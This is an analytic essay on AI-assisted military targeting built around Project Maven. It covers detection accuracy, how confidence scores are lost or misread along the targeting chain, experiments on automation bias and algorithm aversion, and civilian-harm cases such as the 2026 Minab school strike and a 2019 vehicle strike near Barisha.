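Public figures on Maven's accuracy are few and old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy for people, vehicles and types of building a week after the first combat trials began in late 2017. Kraus reports much worse performance in the early deployment in Somalia, where special forces at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it had improved enough to help them, more than half its detections were wrong.

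Both figures could be true, because "accuracy" can mean different things. Suppose a video shows 100 vehicles. The software finds 80 of them but also draws 100 boxes around rocks and shadows. It has found 80% of the vehicles, yet 100 of its 180 boxes, or 56%, are wrong. Such software can be useful despite many false alarms. During one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

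Changing conditions can also make a model less accurate. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the models had not been prepared for snow or for the tanks they had to find, according to Bateman and Manson. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had suppliers retrain the algorithms overnight, and the algorithms then began to detect objects. Probasco also reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. In both cases people noticed the problem and had engineers on call, but a small unit in a new theatre may not have engineers available.

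The Pentagon has not published an accuracy figure for Maven in Iran. A percentage from an earlier version cannot be used instead, because suppliers have changed the models and the terrain and equipment are different. Maven's scores cannot establish its accuracy either, since Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates that come with classifiers "often dubious".

### Where the uncertainty is lost

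Even if the model produces a good probability, the system can drop it before the commander sees the target. The table follows a hypothetical vehicle through such a system.

| Stage | What a person sees | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | Launcher 0.78, lorry 0.19, other 0.03; image taken at 06:10 | How often such scores have proved right |
| Map | A box labelled "launcher" | The score, and the chance that it is a lorry |
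| Target list | "Missile launcher", coordinates, priority 4 | That the entry rests on a single image |
| Briefing | "100 launchers in the northern sector" | Which of the 100 are doubtful |

People later in the targeting process cannot recover the information that earlier stages dropped, though each stage has a sensible reason to drop it. A map with three numbers beside every vehicle would be unreadable, and a commander with 100 targets to consider needs a short list.

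Suppose 40 of the 100 listed vehicles each have a 0.95 probability of being a launcher, and the other 60 each have a probability of 0.78. About 15 of the 100 will be something else, about 13 of them among the 60. If staff can see the probabilities, they could send a drone to look at those 60 first. Otherwise, they have to check all 100 or pick at random.

The label can also become more specific than the evidence supports. Pierson (2026) notes in *Sensing the Threat* that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, whereas targeting may require telling a T-72 from a T-90. If a model gives 0.95 for "tank", and 70% of the tanks in the area are T-72s, the probability of a T-72 is only about 0.67. An entry that reads "T-72, 0.95" wrongly presents the probability for "tank" as the probability for "T-72".

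Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that handles satellite imagery, writes that there is limited doctrine for handling confidence scores and none that clearly covers how error carries through from one analytic product to the next. Pierson thinks the main result is too much caution, with analysts checking images by hand even where machines do better, and the United States losing time to its rivals. Pierson therefore wants machines to do the first search by default. An imagery agency may distrust every score while an artillery staff under pressure accepts every box the machine draws, and written rules on what a score means would help both.

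### Multiplying probabilities along the chain

Even when every number survives, staff have to combine them. Suppose they plan to strike the commander of an armed group at home. They put the probability that they have the right man at 0.9, the probability that his address is current at 0.9, and the probability that he will be there when the weapon arrives at 0.8. If these are independent, meaning that the truth of one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probability that all three hold is

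0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648,

or about 65%. In 100 such strikes, about 35 would fail to hit an enemy commander, although no number in the file was below 0.8. The weapon would still hit the house and anyone inside.

However, the three errors are probably not independent. In 100 strikes, the identity is wrong in 10, the address in 10 and the timing in 20. This means 40 strikes fail if no two errors occur in the same strike, but only 20 fail if the errors overlap as much as possible. So even if all three figures are right, the combined probability of success could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

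Errors tend to overlap when the judgements rest on the same evidence. Staff may have used one phone to identify the man, find the address and judge that someone is at home now. If he has given the phone to his brother, all three judgements may be wrong together. Overlap on its own would raise the combined probability above 0.65, but staff probably calculated all three figures assuming the phone was still his. If the probability that it is still his is only 0.85, and the strike fails whenever it is not, the combined probability drops to 0.85 × 0.648, or about 0.55.

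For vehicles, the dependence can be reversed. Real launchers move often to avoid attack, while a farm lorry that looks like one may stay parked for weeks. Suppose software flags 100 vehicles, of which 90 are launchers and 10 are lorries. By the time of the strike, half the launchers have left and all the lorries are still there. Lorries are now 10 of the remaining 55 vehicles, so the share of mistakes has risen from 10% to 18%. A vehicle confirmed to be still in place is therefore slightly less likely to be a launcher, though an officer would naturally find the confirmation reassuring.

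### Likelihood and confidence

Intelligence analysts have a partial remedy in ODNI's analytic standards (Intelligence Community Directive 203), which separate likelihood from confidence in the evidence. A research paper from the National Intelligence University found that guidance on setting confidence levels gives the most weight to source quality. Some of the guidance also includes how many assumptions the analyst made, how hard the question was and whether the enemy might be using deception. Even so, senior readers were confused when an assessment put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

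Machine learning adds to the confusion because engineers use "confidence" for the score itself. An officer who reads "launcher, confidence 0.9" may think the evidence is strong. In the directive's terms, a calibrated score of 0.9 from one blurred image could mean "very likely, with low confidence". A target list could easily separate probability from confidence by giving each its own column, with a confidence entry such as "low: single satellite image, no second source, decoys reported nearby".

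The directive sets standards for intelligence analysts, and an amended version requires them to have annual training in it. But an artillery officer who accepts a box on a map is not writing an intelligence assessment. Stenson (2026) reported in *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* that the Army was preparing an eight-hour practical course in March 2026 for soldiers who will operate Maven. The course would be a good place to teach the difference between the two kinds of confidence.

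### Language models inside the platform

The platform added Anthropic's Claude, a large language model, in late 2024. The Pentagon has since dropped Claude in a dispute over permitted uses, and other companies, including OpenAI, are taking over its role. According to Klare, commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. Bateman and Manson add that language models sped up the steps between finding a target and deciding what to do about it, but did not find targets in images.

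Uncertainty is easily lost in rankings and summaries. A ranking by importance may put a senior commander identified with a probability of 0.4 above a radar station identified with a probability of 0.95. If one report mentions a "possible launcher" and another a "vehicle consistent with a launcher", a model might drop both qualifications and write that two reports identify a launcher.

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) objects to early products that offered a single chat assistant for everything from identifying enemy units to sending commands to drones. Developers can test a tool for one defined task, but users of an all-purpose assistant are likely to use it for untested tasks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose narrower jobs for language models, such as removing sensitive material from a document before it goes to an ally. A reviewer can compare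 the edited document with the original, which is much easier than checking whether a suggested plan of attack would work.

### Uses beyond targeting

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that armed forces should use this kind of software for other slow, labour-intensive work, and they examine two cases. The first is supplying ammunition to artillery units, which will use it up faster if Maven speeds up their targeting. Staff now piece together information on stocks, orders and delivery routes from calls, emails and spreadsheets, and the units' supply reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The second is the 72-hour cycle for planning air missions, where scheduling software like the kind parcel companies use could work out which aircraft should fly where.

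In both cases, they see access to data as a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because much of the information is kept in individual units' files. The tools they describe do not yet exist, so the savings they hope for are projected from what Maven did for artillery targeting. But the Pentagon is already moving in this direction. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting.

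Forecasting ammunition needs is a promising use partly because staff discover errors quickly, whereas they may never learn that the software has misclassified a person. If the software forecasts that a battery will need 300 shells and the battery fires 450, staff find out within days and can correct the next forecast.

The air-planning case bears on targeting because faster planning would let a commander add dozens of targets at a day or two's notice, which is difficult in the present planning cycle. Staff could use the hours they save to examine each target more closely, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may instead press for planning with even fewer people and less time.

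## How do people respond to a machine's probability?

Human review prevents mistakes only if reviewers reject wrong recommendations more often than right ones. They can fail to do this because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should make them doubt it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to think it better than their own judgement.

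People have died both when operators rejected a machine's output and when they relied on it. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries caused two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, blame these partly on errors in automatic identification and partly on units habitually leaving the system on its automatic settings.

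### Cadets and civilians on the same task

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets did ten timed rounds. In most of these they gave an answer, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

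The cadets were harder to mislead than the public. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against a guide, cadets had an 8% chance of following a wrong algorithm and the public had an 18% chance, according to the study's statistical model. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an "extensively tested" adviser as for one still in testing. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference to them. The young civilians barely responded to either description.

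Military training may explain the gap, but so might skill at the task. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers, so the civilians had more reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

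Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias, but this figure is probably misleading. The cadets' percentage comes from 516 rounds, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with algorithmic advice, even those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

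The 702 civilians came from Horowitz and Kahn's survey of 9,000 adults, which also tested whether knowing about AI changes how people use it. The probability of switching after algorithmic advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. The researchers think people with a little knowledge are confident about AI without recognising its limits. The differences are modest, and switching was not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time.

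### Random advice and simulated killing

People deferred far more in an experiment where they could not check the advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two simulations of drone strikes, one with 135 people at a university and one online with 423. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. They rated their confidence and then received a robot's opinion, which they did not know was random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

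When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their first answers had been right 72% and 65% of the time, but after a disagreement their final answers were right only 54% and 41% of the time. Participants who kept their answer after the robot agreed became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

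Deferring to an adviser can be reasonable. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time, an adviser is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about a yes-or-no question, the probability that the person is right is

(0.72 × 0.10) / (0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90) = 0.22,

so the person should switch. If the adviser is right only half the time, the same calculation gives 0.72, and the person should ignore the disagreement. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. Nobody had shown them any record of its accuracy, and the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Their error was to assume that it was good.

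Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military identification. The participants were not a military sample, and they could not look at the missing symbol again, whereas a targeting officer can sometimes ask for another drone pass. But an officer who sees only a man's name and rating has even less information than the participants did.

### Experiments with military personnel

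Experiments with military samples produced different results. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information, and the experiments found no automation bias.

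This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically obey software, but weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because refusing more strikes helps only if the refused strikes are the wrong ones. The effect of the added detail is ambiguous for the same reason. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the detail led to "more thoughtful evaluations", but it would not improve review if it made people approve good and bad recommendations alike. The participants also made simulated decisions, without the pressure on the officers who described approving Lavender's names in about 20 seconds each. Shereshevsky himself calls it a single study with clear limitations.

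Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia for *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon, a phone or a camera. Some clips had right or wrong labels like those that image-recognition software adds, and others had none. The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision about shooting.

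The researchers suggest that the trainees relied on their own eyes, partly because the briefing warned that labels could be wrong. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), limits the finding to fairly straightforward situations in which people feel confident about what they see.

Confident trainees could still be wrong. If the researchers used an ordinary logistic model, their estimates for one set of clips imply that trainees decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera, meaning they usually shot the person with the camera. Correct labels did not measurably help, but with only 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

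*Robots in the moral loop* also found scepticism in a military field study of ethical advice from a robot or a human. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none reported following the robot blindly. But people may defer to a machine without noticing or admitting it, so what they write afterwards is weaker evidence than whether they changed their decisions.

### What pushes people towards one error or the other

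These experiments probably disagree partly because their participants differed in what they could check. The Australians could see the stranger and the cadets had a guide to the aircraft, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only a fading memory. The groups differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation. But in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, people who changed their answers had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, against 66 for those who kept theirs.

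Horowitz and Kahn found that switching rose by about three percentage points in harder rounds. Those rounds gave participants less time and showed more obscured aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of time pressure from that of poor evidence.

Reviewers can become careless when a system has a good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An analyst who reviews 20 cases a day, using software that is wrong once in 100 cases, will encounter an error about once a week and may have stopped looking for errors by then.

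People can also trust a system too little after seeing it make a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, notes that ten reported over-reliance or related biases, but it also describes clinicians whose trust fell sharply after they saw an AI system err, even though it was still performing as well as expected. A targeting analyst who sees one notorious misidentification might likewise start rejecting good detections.

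Expertise in the subject may matter more than expertise in AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students tended to disagree with cybersecurity advice when it came from AI. Students who knew more about security agreed with the recommendations more often, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference. This result does not fully match Horowitz and Kahn's curve, though the sample was small and the task was different.

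Tiredness can distort how confident people are in their judgements. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve their performance when they were alert, but detection with the cues did not get worse as they tired. However, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst who tells a supervisor how sure they are may therefore mislead them.

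How far these results apply also depends on when people see the machine's advice. Both the cadets and Holbrook and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before seeing it. An analyst using Maven often sees the software's box first and then decides whether to accept it, which may make independent judgement harder. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of thought before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, but they still need testing in military work.

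Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one kind of military AI do not always apply to another. Results from these experiments may not carry over either. For example, a cadet's response to advice about an aircraft's tail is weak evidence of how an intelligence officer will respond to a rating based on a man's phone contacts.

### Words, numbers and error estimates

Most of these experiments gave people a verdict, such as "enemy", without a probability. Research on how to express uncertainty comes mainly from intelligence analysis done by people. In 1951, US analysts agreed to call a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior intelligence official, then asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Official definitions have since narrowed the ranges, but a commander who would act at 75% but not at 60% still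 cannot decide from the word "likely" alone.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. People who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions than people who received words, and more willing to gather further information. This is evidence against the common objection that numbers make a guess look like a measurement and so encourage rash decisions. But when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the least accurate respondents. The findings support giving commanders numbers if someone checks the estimators' record, but they do not show how commanders respond when the number comes from software.

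An error estimate should help a reviewer decide when to defer. Suppose a reviewer working alone identifies 80% of vehicles correctly as launchers or lorries. The software is also right 80% of the time, but it gives half its answers a probability of 0.95 and the other half 0.65. If the reviewer knows only the overall figure and the two make independent errors, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree, so the software doesn't improve accuracy. If the reviewer can see the probabilities, the best policy is to follow the software at 0.95 and trust their own judgement at 0.65, which makes them right 87.5% of the time.

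This policy works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If enemy decoys reduce the accuracy of answers rated 0.95 to 60%, the policy gives 70% accuracy, which is worse than ignoring the software.

In the cadet experiment, cadets deferred more to the adviser described as extensively tested than to the one described as still in testing. The researchers had randomised the advice, so the first adviser was no more accurate. An impressive error estimate might persuade people in the same way, whether or not it is true. None of these experiments gave military personnel a calibrated probability with an error estimate and measured whether their decisions improved, so better decisions are a plausible but untested benefit.

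### What a reviewer needs to catch errors

A reviewer needs evidence that could show the machine's output is wrong. For a suspected launcher, this might be a new image from another sensor, which the reviewer judges before seeing the software's label. For a person, it might be a report from a source who knows them, as long as that report is not already part of the score. Rereading the phone records that produced the score would add very little.

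Getting that evidence and thinking about it both take time. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will handle technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, such as whether a strike is lawful. But the error may be in those details. An officer who spends an hour weighing the military value of killing a commander will not learn by doing so that the address belongs to the commander's cousin.

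Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and refusing must not be harder or riskier for them than approving. In the experiments, participants could reject advice without consequences. On a targeting staff, someone who must write a page to justify each refusal but can approve with one click will probably refuse less often. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may require staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals against automation bias would not fix that, because they would be following orders.

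Finally, commanders need to know whether review works, and they cannot judge that from the rejection rate alone. Suppose software nominates 100 vehicles, ten of them wrongly, and each of two reviewers rejects ten. The first rejects eight of the wrong ones and two good ones, leaving two errors among the 90 approved. The second rejects one wrong one and nine good ones, leaving nine errors among 90. Both have a rejection rate of 10%, but the second catches no more errors than rejecting ten vehicles at random would on average.

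To tell them apart, supervisors could mix cases with known answers into the reviewers' work during exercises, then measure how many wrong nominations and how many right ones each reviewer rejects. The cases should look ordinary and arrive at the usual pace, or reviewers will realise they are being tested and take more care.

### The comparison with unaided people

Defenders of these systems rightly reply that people make mistakes without software too. In Holbrook and colleagues' first experiment, 28% of identifications were wrong before the robot gave any opinion. Participants' tendency to defer to the robot did so much harm because its advice was random, and would have helped if the advice had been good.

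The table shows roughly how much, using that experiment's figures. It assumes that people working alone are right 72% of the time, keep their answer when the adviser agrees, and switch 58% of the time when it disagrees, whether or not their first answer was right.

| Adviser's accuracy | Person alone | Person with adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 59% |
| 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% |

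With the best adviser, the person improves by ten percentage points but still does worse than the adviser alone, because people sometimes reject its correct advice. Researchers who compared only aided and unaided people would miss this shortfall. They might also credit the software with a benefit that a second human opinion would have provided.

A fair trial would randomly assign cases from one set, with independently established answers, to people alone, software alone, people with software, and pairs of people who judge separately and then compare answers. The participants should be serving analysts working full shifts at a realistic pace. The researchers should count civilians wrongly identified as fighters separately from fighters missed, since a single accuracy figure gives both errors equal weight. Some cases should include decoys or unfamiliar terrain, where the software's advice is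 likely to be worst.

The trial should also count total errors, because software changes how many targets a staff can produce. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. Suppose a human-led staff nominates 100 targets a year and 10% are wrong. It would make ten mistakes, while a staff using AI to nominate 50 a day would make about 180 a year even if only 1% were wrong.

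## What do known strikes show about error and civilian harm?

Armed forces rarely disclose whether software helped to choose a particular target, so outsiders have few cases for judging whether it raises or lowers civilian harm. The best-documented case is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. The error that put the school on the target list was probably human. There is still dispute over whether software made people less likely to catch it.

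### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps inside one compound. By 2016, the school had its own entrance and a fence separated it from the base, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The American target record still listed the building as part of a naval base.

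The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years late with an automated replacement. The Decoder reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, so the Minab record was not an isolated case.

In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the target database, and the note never reached commanders. Bloomberg reported the note on 27 June 2026, according to the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az (2026). The Decoder credits the same account to the Los Angeles Times but quotes the DIA's answer to Bloomberg's questions, so the newspaper was probably carrying Bloomberg's story rather than confirming it independently.

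Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the record. In a letter to the defence secretary, Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, asks why the department ignored the analyst's concerns and kept revalidating the school as a military target. Bloomberg's account suggests instead that the people who revalidated it never saw the analyst's note. New rules on handling objections would help only if someone had read the note and overruled the analyst.

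Commanders did have a more general warning. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date and needed checking again. A later CNN report by Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, repeats the sources' claim that senior commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The anonymous sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school. One also said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes at Minab. It is unclear whether this was the tool the analyst used.

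Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether it also asked for vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies. A former senior intelligence official, quoted by The Decoder, called it unthinkable to skip that step for the first day of a campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that reviewers normally recheck each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can have computer-vision software compare old and new images if something looks odd. This was another chance to catch the error, but a reviewer with only the old record and an old image would have had little reason to ask for the comparison.

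The missile struck in the first hours of the war, as the children were starting their school week. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the preliminary finding, who said Central Command had taken the coordinates from outdated DIA data. Missiles also hit at least six other buildings on the base, two of them in the middle of the roof. Polskie Radio, the Polish broadcaster, quotes Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, as calling the strikes "perfectly precise". Bryant concluded that the attackers had most likely misidentified the school, and this explanation fits the evidence better than a stray missile does.

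Accounts of the death toll differ. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) reports two Iranian figures: 182 people, 168 of them children, from state media, and at least 175 from Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. In March, the US public broadcaster NPR put the toll at no fewer than 165 in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). Bloomberg gave lower figures. In June it reported that about 120 children had been killed, and in September that more than 150 people had, including 123 children. Kaine also writes of over 150 civilians, most of them children.

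### The investigation

An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, the routine check on what a strike hit, and the results suggested that the United States was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had reached the same conclusion and the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation.

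Members of Congress say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a report in April. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers were still demanding the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In a letter dated 24 July, Kaine asked who still had to approve the report and set a deadline of 14 August for answers. President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran, said in July that he doubted there could be "a conclusive report".

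By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because it had to be independent of every agency with a role in the strike. That is a fair reason to keep the DIA from judging its own data, but it doesn't justify keeping the lessons from other commanders. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had restricted the interviews to a handful of officers while American forces were still striking Iran.

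According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), Bloomberg reported in September that the internal investigation blamed outdated intelligence, late updates to satellite images and excessive trust in artificial intelligence. These are the most recent detailed findings, but the finding about artificial intelligence is hard to reconcile with what officials told The New York Times (2026) in March, which was that they thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

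"Excessive trust" could describe different failures. Staff might have assumed that the software had checked every target against recent images when it had not, in which case the remedy is to tell them what the software does and does not check. Or a program might have examined the building and wrongly confirmed it as military, in which case the model itself needs fixing.

### Old data or too many targets?

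The former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists years before a war. The Minab base was a planned target, probably from a list that Central Command had kept for decades. The armed forces use AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, so it played a smaller role in targeting a building already on file. The officials thought analysts had overlooked both changes in the images and public information about the school, which appeared in Iranian business listings.

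Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told reporters that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. According to The Decoder, he said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was already hard to find people to do the work.

Critics put more of the blame on pace. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems largely worked as programmed but the people behind them may be unable to keep up. Critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing in September, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

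Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, added that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism also matters for civilian harm, because the argument for accepting some extra risk of error depends on what the extra strikes achieve.

No public evidence shows that Maven nominated the school. The Decoder repeats earlier reports that the language model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest.

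Both explanations can be true. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and reviewers had failed to correct it even when they had time, so speed did not create the error and extra time alone might not have removed it. But if CNN's sources are right, the platform had flagged the information to commanders as old, and they chose not to wait for the checks. That would support the critics, although the pressure to hurry came from the war's planners as well as from the software that made a long target list possible.

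The delay might have been short. Suppose, hypothetically, that 300 of the first 1,000 targets carried an alert, and an analyst needed two hours to compare each one with new images, maps and online listings. The 600 hours of work would take 20 analysts three days on ten-hour shifts. The real number of alerts may have been much larger. Commanders could also have left the unchecked targets for later in the campaign, when most of the buildings would still have been there.

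### Why a well-calibrated model would not have saved the school

Many software calculations about a planned strike assume that the target record is correct. Software may correctly estimate which weapon suits a building and how likely that weapon is to destroy it, even if the building is a school. A collateral damage estimate would also have left out the pupils if staff counted the whole building as military.

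Suppose instead that a model estimates the probability that each building's record is correct. A hypothetical list has 1,000 buildings recorded as military, of which 980 are military and 20 are schools. The model has learned that such records are correct 98% of the time, so it gives every building a 0.98 probability of being military. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish a school from a barracks, and a commander who approves the whole list will bomb 20 schools.

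The model would be more useful if it took the age of each record into account. Suppose 900 of the records are recent and contain nine errors, while the other 100 are more than seven years old and contain 11. The model could then give each recent record a 0.99 probability of being correct and each old one 0.89. It would still be calibrated, and staff who checked only the 100 old records could find 11 of the 20 errors. The alerts in the Pentagon's platform served a similar purpose without using probabilities. They did not protect people at Minab because commanders could approve a strike without acting on them.

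Checking the same record again adds nothing, but new evidence can change the estimate a great deal. Suppose that 90% of schools appear as schools in an online listing, and that 1% of military buildings do so by mistake. If a building rated 0.98 turns out to have such a listing, the probability that it is military becomes

(0.98 × 0.01) / (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.35.

A single search would have changed the model's assessment from a near-certain military target to a probable school. But the model can make this correction only if it treats the old record as evidence that may be wrong, rather than as a fact with a probability of 1, which no listing can change.

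### The vehicle at Barisha

Software reportedly played a more direct part in a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on it. According to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven's algorithms then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

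Shabibi connects this detection with the attack on a vehicle carrying three farm labourers home from an olive press. Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo died. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some use of his left hand, and later described the attack to NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Katrina Manson's book on the project, so the evidence for it is Manson's reporting rather than an official record.

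If this account is right, the detector correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it and whether they posed a threat. An object detector cannot determine either. Even a calibrated probability of 0.99 that the object was a vehicle would not have been evidence that the men were fighters.

A more sensitive detector gives a commander more objects to decide about, sometimes within minutes. Finding more objects reduces civilian harm only if someone can identify them before shooting. Without Maven, the Americans might never have noticed the vehicle, and the three men might have driven home. In another raid, the same software could reveal a family approaching a target in time for the commander to hold fire.

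### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, a joint project of The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, also compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven's algorithms arrived. Airwars' version, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), cites Manson's book and dates their arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the figures in the first three rows below. The last row divides the deaths by the strikes.

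| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

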